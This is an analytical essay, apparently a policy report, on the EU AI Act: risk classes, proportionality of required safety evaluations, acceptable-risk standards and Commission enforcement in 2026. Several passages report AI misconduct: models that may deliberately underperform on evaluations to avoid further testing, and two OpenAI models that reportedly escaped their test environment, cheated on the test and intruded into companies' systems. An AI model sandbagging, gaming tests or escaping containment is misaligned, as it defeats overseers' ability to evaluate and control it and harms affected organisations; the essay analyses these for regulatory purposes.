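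Ebers also objects that the Act considers harms and ignores benefits. Suppose that one diagnostic system finds 95% of tumours but nobody can explain its reasoning, while another finds 85% and its reasoning can be explained. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the first would find 100 more. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to argue that such a benefit outweighs a risk, but Ebers says it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off. His objection is strongest for medicine, where patients can also die because a useful system isn't used. However, the Act does give benefits some weight, since the Commission must consider them when it adds a use to the high-risk list.

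The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, supported his research, but anyone can check most of his examples against the text of the Act. He thinks the Commission could fix much of this through guidelines and delegated acts, without a new law.

### Companies that assess themselves

Risk classes matter less if nobody checks whether companies have applied them correctly. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) noted in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that most providers of high-risk systems would certify themselves under the original proposal. The final Act kept self-certification for most of the uses in Annex III. Levy and Perl cite Ebers for the same criticism, along with research that attributes the broad exemptions in Article 6 to industry lobbying.

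The provider of a CV screener therefore decides for itself whether the tool is exempt and, if it isn't, whether it meets the requirements. A company that wrongly claims an exemption avoids nearly all the high-risk duties and may go unnoticed until an authority asks for its reasons or a rejected applicant complains. Registration makes such claims easier to find, but in July 2026 the legislators reduced the information providers must register.

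Self-assessment is still defensible for many products. Outside assessors would be expensive, and Europe might not have enough of them for thousands of systems. The authorities can also inspect a system later and fine the provider. As in the testing game, though, fines deter providers only if the authorities catch enough offenders.

### Top-down and bottom-up regulation

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also adjusts duties to risk but leaves more of the assessment to the organisation that uses the data. Before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk, an organisation must assess the effects on people and decide on safeguards. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the data protection authority. Lawyers call this bottom-up regulation, in contrast to the AI Act's top-down classes.

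A bakery that ranks 12 job applicants a year and a multinational that ranks two million might use similar software to do it. Under the AI Act, the software is high-risk in both cases. Under the GDPR, each employer has to consider its own circumstances, and the multinational would need to do much more because an error in its software could affect far more people.

Bottom-up assessment uses what the company knows about its own product. But the company also has a reason to find that the risk is low, and a small firm may not know how to assess it. The AI Act combines bottom-up assessment with top-down sorting. The legislators decide that recruitment software is high-risk, and the provider must then identify the particular risks of its own tool. Top-down sorting plays an even smaller part for frontier models. The computing threshold determines who has the extra duties, but developers do most of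 the work of finding out what could go wrong. This resembles the voluntary safety frameworks, except that the AI Office can demand to see the work and the Commission can fine a developer that does it badly.

### Ranking risks to rights

Even an honest and competent assessor can't rank every risk by measurement alone. Orwat and colleagues argue that concepts such as human dignity, privacy and fairness have several reasonable interpretations, so somebody has to choose an interpretation before anyone can measure the risk.

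Recruitment shows how two standards of fairness can conflict. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, a tool that picks exactly the qualified applicants selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The tool treats equally qualified people equally, but it fails a standard that requires men and women to have the same chance of selection. Women's lower chance is perhaps a result of earlier discrimination in education. No tool can satisfy both standards here, and more data would not settle which one the law should protect.

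Somebody also has to decide how to add up harms. A rule that accepts a small loss of privacy for a million people in return for catching a few criminals may look good on average and still wrong the people it affects most. Ebers goes further than Orwat and colleagues, arguing that risk classes do not suit rights at all because an interference with a right is either lawful or unlawful. That seems too strong, since a legislature can ask beforehand which kinds of software are most likely to lead to discrimination, even if judges decide after the event whether an employer discriminated.

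Orwat and colleagues worry most about who makes these choices. The proposal they studied spread them among legislators, standards bodies and the companies. They fear that engineers will settle moral questions in technical standards with little public debate. This difficulty arises less often with catastrophic risks, since almost everyone agrees that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, and the main disagreement is over how likely one is.

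### No number for acceptable risk

Levy and Perl argue that no major framework, in the EU or elsewhere, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a method for checking that a system meets the limit. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which could mean one error in a hundred or one in a million.

In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Under one proposal, a public authority would set a similar limit for an AI system and define the conditions in which the system must meet it. A statistical tool would then feed the system many slightly altered inputs and estimate how often it fails, without examining its internal workings. On small neural networks, where an exact calculation was possible, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

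How strict the limit can be depends on how much testing is practical. If a system passes a number of independent, realistic trials without a single failure, a standard rule in statistics gives, with 95% confidence:

*true failure rate < 3 ÷ number of trials*

To show that a braking system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a billion, the tester needs about three billion. Simulation can run that many trials, but the results are good evidence only if the simulated roads resemble real ones.

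The method suits a braking system better than a frontier model. Levy and Perl's tool measures failures from random disturbances and excludes deliberate attacks, but someone who wants help with a weapon will keep trying until a request works. Their criticism of the law is right, but their remedy does not cover the misuse that most worries people about frontier models. A legislature could still set numerical limits for the narrower products that make up most of the high-risk class.

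### The case for fixed classes

The best reply to these criticisms is that a list of high-risk uses is easy for companies to apply. A firm that sells recruitment software knows that it has the duties set for high-risk systems without hiring someone to estimate the probability of discrimination, and a regulator doesn't have to argue with each firm about its estimate. Orwat and colleagues, despite their doubts about ranking risks, agree that clear criteria give legal certainty and help developers plan and invest.

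A list can also be cheaper overall, even if it puts some products in the wrong class. Suppose that 10,000 firms each need €20,000 for a full risk assessment of their own, but only €2,000 to look up their class. The list saves €180 million. If every harmless product in the high-risk class costs its maker €200,000 in needless compliance, then:

*break-even number of harmless products = €180 million ÷ €200,000 = 900*

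The list is cheaper as long as it wrongly burdens fewer than 900 of the 10,000 products. These figures are invented and leave out the harm from dangerous products that the list misses. The comparison also assumes that firms classify themselves correctly, which favors the alternative.

Legal certainty has come more slowly than this argument suggests. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on the high-risk class, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft in June. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when they are final.

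Fixed classes also need regular correction. The European Commission has to review the high-risk list every year (European Commission, 2025), which gives it a chance to act on Ebers's complaint about missing evidence. But in a 2026 report on whether the lists needed changes, the Commission acknowledged that it had little experience to draw on because much of the Act did not yet apply. Good evidence about the high-risk class will probably not be available until companies have to comply with its rules.

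## How the legal test of proportionality limits each duty

A company can tell from its product's risk class which duties it has, but not how far each one goes. For example, the developer of a frontier model must evaluate it for systemic risk, but an evaluation can mean an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or months of simulated attacks on real software. In the EU, the principle of proportionality limits both what legislators may demand when they write a duty and what the Commission may demand when it applies one.

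### The three steps

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union (*Title I Common Provisions*), EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Judges had developed this principle before the treaties mentioned it. Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, an encyclopedia entry, dates its importance in reviewing European measures to 1970 and cites the 1989 *Schräder* judgment, in which the Court of Justice accepted it as a general principle of Community law. In *Jippes* (2001), a later case about a ban on vaccinating livestock against foot-and-mouth disease, the Court said that a measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, and that where several measures would work, the authorities must choose the least onerous (CVCE, *The exercise of powers*).

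Lawyers usually divide the test into three steps. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI. A measure is suitable if it consistently serves the purpose of the law behind it, with at least minimal effect. It is necessary if nothing less restrictive would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

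Suppose an authority wants to keep thieves from copying a developer's model weights. An order to publish the developer's training data would be unsuitable, since it would do nothing to prevent theft. An order to move every server into a guarded bunker would be unnecessary if encryption and stricter access rules protected the weights equally well. Even if only the bunker would protect them, the burden of the order could still outweigh its benefit for a weak model that nobody is likely to steal.

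### Why judges seldom overrule a technical decision

In practice, the test is easier for authorities to pass than it sounds. Amazon, for example, unsuccessfully challenged the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU have extra duties to assess the systemic risks of their services, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to some of their data. Amazon argued that an online shop does not cause such risks and that lighter measures would have been enough.

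In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union agreed that the duties could be expensive and interfered with the freedom to conduct a business, a fundamental right with its own test for limits. But it noted that the legislature has broad discretion over political, economic and social choices and complex assessments. According to the court's press release, *DSA* (2025), it found no "manifest error" in the view that large marketplaces can pose systemic risks, and it did not consider the user threshold arbitrary. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reports that Amazon intended to appeal.

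A developer that challenged the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would probably face the same lenient review. Showing that computing power is a crude measure of danger would not be enough, since the number of users is also crude.

Judges look more closely at how an authority reached a technical decision than at whether they would have made the same one. Mougan and colleagues cite a 1991 case on regulators' discretion in technical matters. The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted it exempted from customs duty, but the Commission refused because it thought European manufacturers made an equivalent instrument. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed room for its own technical judgement, but declared the decision invalid because the Commission's experts lacked the relevant scientific knowledge and the university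 had had no chance to put its case. An AI developer might therefore do better to challenge the AI Office's reasoning and choice of experts than to argue that a different safety test would have been wiser.

Not all national judges accept such leniency. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, largely because it found the ruling's proportionality review too weak. *Balancing Competences* notes that the judgment drew attention to proportionality as a limit on the EU's powers, although most commentators focused on the conflict between the courts.

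### Choosing a test of hacking ability

Since courts leave regulators so much discretion, regulators need their own method for deciding what is proportionate. Mougan and colleagues propose one for deciding when a regulator may require a particular safety evaluation. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, which held the workshops behind the article, although all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

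On the benefit side they put *informational value*, meaning how much an evaluation reveals about the risk in question. It depends on four qualities:

- A realistic evaluation reproduces the conditions of an actual attack, such as incomplete information.
- A sensitive one registers changes in ability, which it can't do if every model passes or every model fails.
- A specific one measures skills that an attacker would need.
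- A rigorous one gives valid and repeatable results.

The other side is *burden*, which includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run an evaluation. It also includes intrusiveness, such as when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt a service that customers are using.

Suppose regulators could score informational value from 0 to 100, and anything below 25 was too uninformative to be suitable. The scores and costs in this table are invented.

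| Evaluation | Informational value | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on general programming | 10 | €2,000 | Unsuitable |
| Screening test | 30 | €10,000 | May be required |
| Screening test on the developer's own servers | 30 | €40,000 | Unnecessary, because the ordinary screening test is as informative |
| Realistic test | 60 | €150,000 | May be required |
| Realistic test with hired hackers | 55 | €200,000 | Unnecessary, because the ordinary realistic test is better and cheaper |
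| Full-scale test | 85 | €900,000 | May be required |

The three remaining evaluations form a Pareto frontier, meaning that for each of them, no other test on the list costs less and is at least as informative. A developer can't object to the full-scale test on the ground that the screening test is cheaper, because the screening test is also less informative. The necessity step therefore rules out wasteful tests but doesn't settle whether to require a cheap, rough test or an expensive, thorough one.

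That choice belongs to the balancing step. Moving from the screening test to the realistic one costs €140,000 for 30 more points, or about €4,700 a point. Moving from there to the full-scale test costs €750,000 for 25 more, or €30,000 a point. Paying €30,000 a point may be reasonable for a model that millions of people will use but unreasonable for a minor one.

Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size and how much it caused its own difficulties. Presumably, a company that leaves one week for testing before a launch could not complain that a two-week test is too disruptive.

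The article compares three real evaluation methods that test a model on hacking tasks in a controlled environment. HonestCyberEval, which one of the article's authors helped develop, is the simplest. It shows the model the relevant code, including flaws the testers have planted. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. Failure is more informative, since a model that can't exploit a flaw even with this help is unlikely to do so in a real attack. The method is also cheap to set up and run.

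BountyBench comes closer to the working conditions of security professionals and covers more stages of an attack. Its wider range of tasks helps evaluators see where a model fails and tell a mediocre model from a good one, but they have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied collection of flaws and tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation. It has more examples of each task, which makes its results statistically more reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

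Each method can be run in a smaller or larger version, for instance with fewer or more tasks, so its value and burden vary. Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three methods have versions on the frontier. A regulator could therefore lawfully require any of them, depending on the model.

### Starting cheaply

A regulator can avoid choosing the wrong test by starting with a light one and requiring further tests only if the result is inconclusive or worrying, or if the model scores too high for the test to measure its ability. In the hacking example, the developer would first run HonestCyberEval. If the model clearly failed, testing for this risk could stop there. Otherwise, the regulator could ask for BountyBench and then CyberGym, until it was confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

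With the invented costs from the table, full-scale tests of ten models would cost €9 million. If all ten took the screening test, four went on to the realistic test and one of those to the full-scale test, the total would be:

*10 × €10,000 + 4 × €150,000 + 1 × €900,000 = €1.6 million*

The saving depends on weak models failing early. A frontier developer would save little, because a model that can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would presumably pass the first stage. The scheme also assumes that a failure reflects the model's real ability. A dangerous model could fail the first stage and avoid further testing if the testers use poor instructions or the model deliberately underperforms. Mougan and colleagues would stop testing only after a convincing and unambiguous failure, but establishing that a failure is genuine takes some work.

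They acknowledge that there is not yet an agreed minimum of informational value that makes a test suitable. There is also no single score like the one in the table, because one test may be more realistic and another more rigorous. Evaluators therefore can't always say whether two tests are equally informative, or whether the more expensive one is unnecessary. There is no formula for weighing information against burden, and not enough research on making good tests cheaper and less intrusive. The final choice, they write, requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Their method is still useful, because a regulator who uses it must explain what a more demanding test would add, and judges can check that explanation.

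### How much safety is enough

A test only shows how large a risk is. Somebody then has to decide how far the provider must reduce it, and safety law offers several standards. The strictest requires reduction *as far as possible*. British safety law uses *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which excuses a company from a precaution only if the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. English judges developed this standard in a 1949 case about a coal miner's death.

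The provider of an AI tool that decides which hospital patients need urgent care could add three precautions. The figures are invented, and a precaution counts as "grossly disproportionate" in this example if it costs more than ten times the harm it prevents, although the law sets no such number.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Plain cost-benefit test | ALARP | As far as possible |
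|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | €100,000 | €1 million | Required | Required | Required |
| A second model that checks the first | €600,000 | €200,000 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Separate trials in hundreds of hospitals | €4 million | €20,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |

A third standard, *acceptable residual risk*, limits the expected harm that remains after precautions. If the tool's expected harm is €1.5 million without precautions, it falls to €500,000 after the first, €300,000 after the second and €280,000 after the third. The provider could stop after the second if the limit were €400,000, but if the limit were €100,000 it could not sell the tool, however much it spent.

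The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined two of these standards. The residual risk of a high-risk system had to be acceptable, and the provider had to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that the second requirement was unworkable, because a provider can always add another precaution and would never know when to stop.

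The evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs when they reduced risks "as far as possible". The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take economic considerations into account. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document. The strict rule had apparently made companies less open about a calculation they were making anyway.

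In practice, manufacturers showed they had done everything possible by following the state of the art, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino think means something close to good industry practice. For AI, that would let the largest developers influence how much risk the law accepts. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that in early 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take to compete with OpenAI.

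They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have introduced a standard of reasonableness and allowed providers to weigh precautions against a system's benefits. To address the objection that a company will resolve doubtful questions in favour of its own profits, they proposed giving safety more weight than cost, as the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle does, and involving regulators and affected groups in deciding what is acceptable. This is fair in principle, but it needs a regulator with the time to give detailed guidance.

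### What Article 9 now requires

The legislators dropped "as far as possible" from this provision. Under the final text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and they may leave only risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying adequate technical information. The final text omits Parliament's explicit weighing of precautions against benefits.

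The text is therefore a compromise that is not very clear. Almost any precaution is technically feasible at some price, so a strict reading could restore the standard that Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised. But the article also requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" between them, which suggests that cost matters.

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, takes the second view and links the acceptable residual risk to ALARP. On this reading, the provider of the hospital tool would need the second model but not the hundreds of trials. Its duties would also grow as technology improved, since a bias that no known method can remove may be acceptable only until someone finds one. This is probably the most sensible reading, because it gives the provider a stopping point and still puts safety above money. However,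 Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, and a court could prefer a plain comparison of costs and benefits. Article 9 does not mention benefits either, so lawyers disagree about whether a system's usefulness can make a larger risk acceptable.

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. At first, the provider will make that judgement, and it must also set its own metrics and thresholds before testing. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared to make such judgements when rights conflict. The duty starts only in December 2027 for most high-risk uses, so courts are unlikely to settle its meaning soon.

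### When the harm is improbable, vast and irreversible

All these standards compare a burden with a risk, which is hard when nobody knows how large the risk is. In that situation, the precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act against a serious threat before scientists have established how likely it is. The Commission's 2000 guidance requires precautionary measures to be proportionate and open to revision when new evidence appears. Precaution and proportionality still conflict when a measure is certain to be expensive and the disaster it might prevent is highly uncertain.

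Suppose that a safeguard costs €500 million and would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe that does €10 trillion of damage. Then:

*expected harm prevented = ½ × probability of the catastrophe × €10 trillion*

| Estimated probability without the safeguard | Expected harm prevented | Compared with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €5 billion | Ten times as much |
| 1 in 10,000 | €500 million | The same |
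| 1 in 1,000,000 | €5 million | One hundredth |

Two competent experts could easily disagree by this much, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes. One would consider the safeguard well worth its cost and the other would consider it a waste. ALARP would not settle the dispute. If gross disproportion again meant a factor of ten, the safeguard would be required at any probability down to 1 in 100,000, and the experts' estimates would still fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

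People who favour precaution answer that an authority can justify the safeguard without being convinced that the pessimist is right. If it gives the pessimist a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise trusts the optimist, the average probability is just over 1 in 10,000, and the safeguard prevents about €505 million of expected harm, slightly more than it costs. They add that a society can recover from wasting €500 million but can't undo a catastrophe. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour ALARP for AI partly because some versions permit greater disproportion as the risk grows.

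Critics reply that anyone can win this argument by describing a large enough disaster. A hundred such safeguards against a hundred speculative dangers would cost €50 billion, and most of that money would prevent nothing. Precautions can also lead to deaths, for instance if they delay a model that would have helped find a new drug. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Teichmann draws on, has argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because both acting and waiting carry risks.

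In the *Pfizer* case of 2002, EU judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not settled whether this use made human infections harder to treat. But they also held that a purely hypothetical risk does not justify a precautionary ban. After the incidents of 2026, hacking by AI agents would easily count as more than a hypothetical risk. The permanent loss of control over an AI system is a harder case, since the evidence consists of experiments, smaller incidents and theoretical arguments. Judges allow authorities considerable discretion, so they would probably accept a restriction if the authority had examined this evidence carefully. A temporary restriction would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

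Testing can reduce some of the disagreement. Mougan and colleagues argue that precaution gives a regulator a strong reason to continue evaluations, even burdensome ones, until it is adequately confident about the risk. In the example, a €900,000 test costs less than 0.2% of the €500 million safeguard, so it makes sense to order the test first if it is safe to wait for the result.

Regulators can apply the proportionality test only to dangers that somebody has thought of. AEI objects that risk-management rules deal at best with harms that developers know or can anticipate. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act's concept of systemic risk turns uncertainty into a flexible legal category without resolving it. That flexibility allows the Commission to respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee, but it also makes it harder for developers to predict what the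 Commission will demand. When there is too little evidence to settle a question, the decision becomes political. The Commission's 2000 guidance, quoted by Fraser and Bello y Villarino, called judging the acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility".

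## Whether a regulator can enforce the rules: the EU since August 2026

EU courts would probably let the Commission demand a lot from AI developers, but the Commission also needs enough staff, information and legal reach to enforce those demands. The best test so far of whether a public authority can supervise frontier developers is the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. By 6 December, it had sent these developers many questions but had not fined anyone.

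### From a letter to a recall

The European Commission normally starts enforcement with a letter to the provider. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition, the Commission may request the documents the Act requires the provider to keep, and anything else needed to judge compliance. The letter must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores the first request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

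If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office may test the model. Article 92 requires it to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

A company could make such a test nearly useless by offering only the public version of its model, with every filter switched on. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, address this by letting the Commission ask for the model's weights, the servers that run it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do. If it appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the past year.

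As a next step, the Commission can order a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation. *Article 93* calls such orders requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office must therefore evaluate a frontier model before better safeguards can be ordered under this clause, and that is probably its hardest technical job.

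The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. A recall would work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

Under the procedural rules, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

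If a provider offers during formal talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks the commitment. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations without a formal finding that they broke the rules. A binding commitment may be the quickest way to get a safeguard in place, but Christoph warns that the AI Office could accept vague assurances, leading other companies to conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

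### One maximum fine for breaches and for silence

The fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover applies to providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The same limit covers breaches of safety duties, unanswered requests, misleading answers and refused access. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for a provider that withholds information or refuses access to its model, but the European Commission's text of Article 101 contains no such tier. The 1% figure comes from another part of the Act. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, it applies to false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products.

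The difference affects whether a developer can save money by hiding evidence. Suppose a developer with €20 billion in turnover has documents that would prove a serious breach, for which it could be fined €600 million. If the maximum fine for withholding the documents were 1% of turnover, or €200 million, the developer could save €400 million by withholding them. Under Article 101, the fine for withholding them can also reach €600 million, so the developer can't count on that saving.

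Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act, and each formal step, including a request for information, restarts this period, normally up to ten years in total. The Commission is therefore unlikely to run out of time, although the model may be obsolete before the case ends.

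A company might also choose to pay the fine rather than obey an order. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties, which would normally grow until the company complied, but sets no rate for them.

### What the Commission did between August and December

The Commission planned to start with technical talks with providers rather than fines. Its online guidance, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. The AI Office had held such talks since 2025.

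Reports give different dates for the first formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. This fits the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) is dated 1 September, by which time the news had spread more widely.

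The often-repeated figure of more than 30 companies overstates the safety effort. According to Euractiv, it refers to questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers got no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

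At first the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 30, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by 12 October Virkkunen had confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from both, and from several Chinese companies. She repeated this two days later at a summit in Dublin, which is probably why some accounts date the requests to 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

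In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, though a final decision might slip to January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced any evaluation of a model or any order to change one.

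### The Hugging Face break-in

These questions go back to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the two OpenAI models left their test environment to cheat on the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar intrusions.

The Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk, including incident reporting, already applied. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of these models must address, so the rules were meant to cover dangers such as an AI model that escapes and hacks a company.

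OpenAI seems to have reported the break-in promptly. It publicly acknowledged the attack around 22 July. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the Commission under the AI Act. But the full extent of the problem took longer to come out. Faisal writes that on 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

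### The exemption for testing before release

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market (Article 2(8)). Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The exemption spares a university or start-up the paperwork for a model that nobody else uses. It makes sense as long as a model under test can't harm anyone outside the laboratory.

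OpenAI could argue that its models escaped during this kind of test, so the duties did not apply. But Faisal reports that Commission officials think the exemption no longer protects a developer once an agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

The Commission has other arguments. One of the two models was Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship. If customers could already use Sol, its test did not take place before release. Developers also have to tell the Commission once it is clear that a model still in training will count as one of the most advanced, a duty that would make little sense if the Act did not cover development at all. Article 2(8) itself does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

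The Commission's case looks fairly strong for a released model and weaker for the unreleased one. Looking at effects fits the Act's purpose, but the exemption is defined by activities, and judges may hesitate to fine a company based on a generous reading of the text. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts questioning how far the Commission's powers extend.

The date of the incident is another difficulty. In July the safety duties already applied but the power to fine did not, so OpenAI would presumably object to a penalty for conduct that nobody could punish at the time.

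The Commission might avoid both problems by building a case on what the companies have done since 2 August with models they already sell. Weak security or poor monitoring would be a breach whether or not the July test was exempt. The Commission's requests would suit such a case because their subjects include security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use.

If a court accepted the exemption for escapes as well, developers would have the fewest duties when a model is newest and they understand it least. Virkkunen told reporters that companies should not market a system they consider very dangerous. A company that followed this advice but kept testing the system internally could then fall outside the rules. Legislators would have to amend the Act to close that gap, because more inspectors would not help.

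### A safety unit of about 40 people

Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models just before enforcement began. A *New York Times* report, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 in September. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group, that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. Growing from 40 to 160 in four years would require an increase of about 41% every year, in competition with companies that pay far more for the same skills.

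Suppose a thorough evaluation occupies five people for four months, and 15 of the 40 are free to do evaluations. Then:

*evaluations a year = (15 × 12) ÷ (5 × 4) = 9*

These staffing figures are invented, but they suggest the scale. Nine evaluations might cover the most important new models from the leading companies, but they would not cover every major update, and they would leave few people for court cases and letters to 30 other firms. Even a large fine deters less when the chance of detection is small, as the deterrence condition in the case for binding rules implies.

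To support the unit, the AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable because they can tell such a small authority where to look. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so the office can concentrate on them, as Black and Baldwin's risk-based regulator would.

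The EU regulator still depends heavily on what AI providers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three civil society groups, including Pour Demain, complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

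Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, also said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. He thinks the Commission has neglected liability for harm caused by AI as well. Virkkunen generally responds to such doubts by saying that the Act provides a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and that the EU will keep enforcing it. In Dublin she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Neither statement addresses Voss's complaint about speed. About seven weeks passed between the Commission's first requests and its public confirmation that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, almost two months later, it had not opened a formal case.

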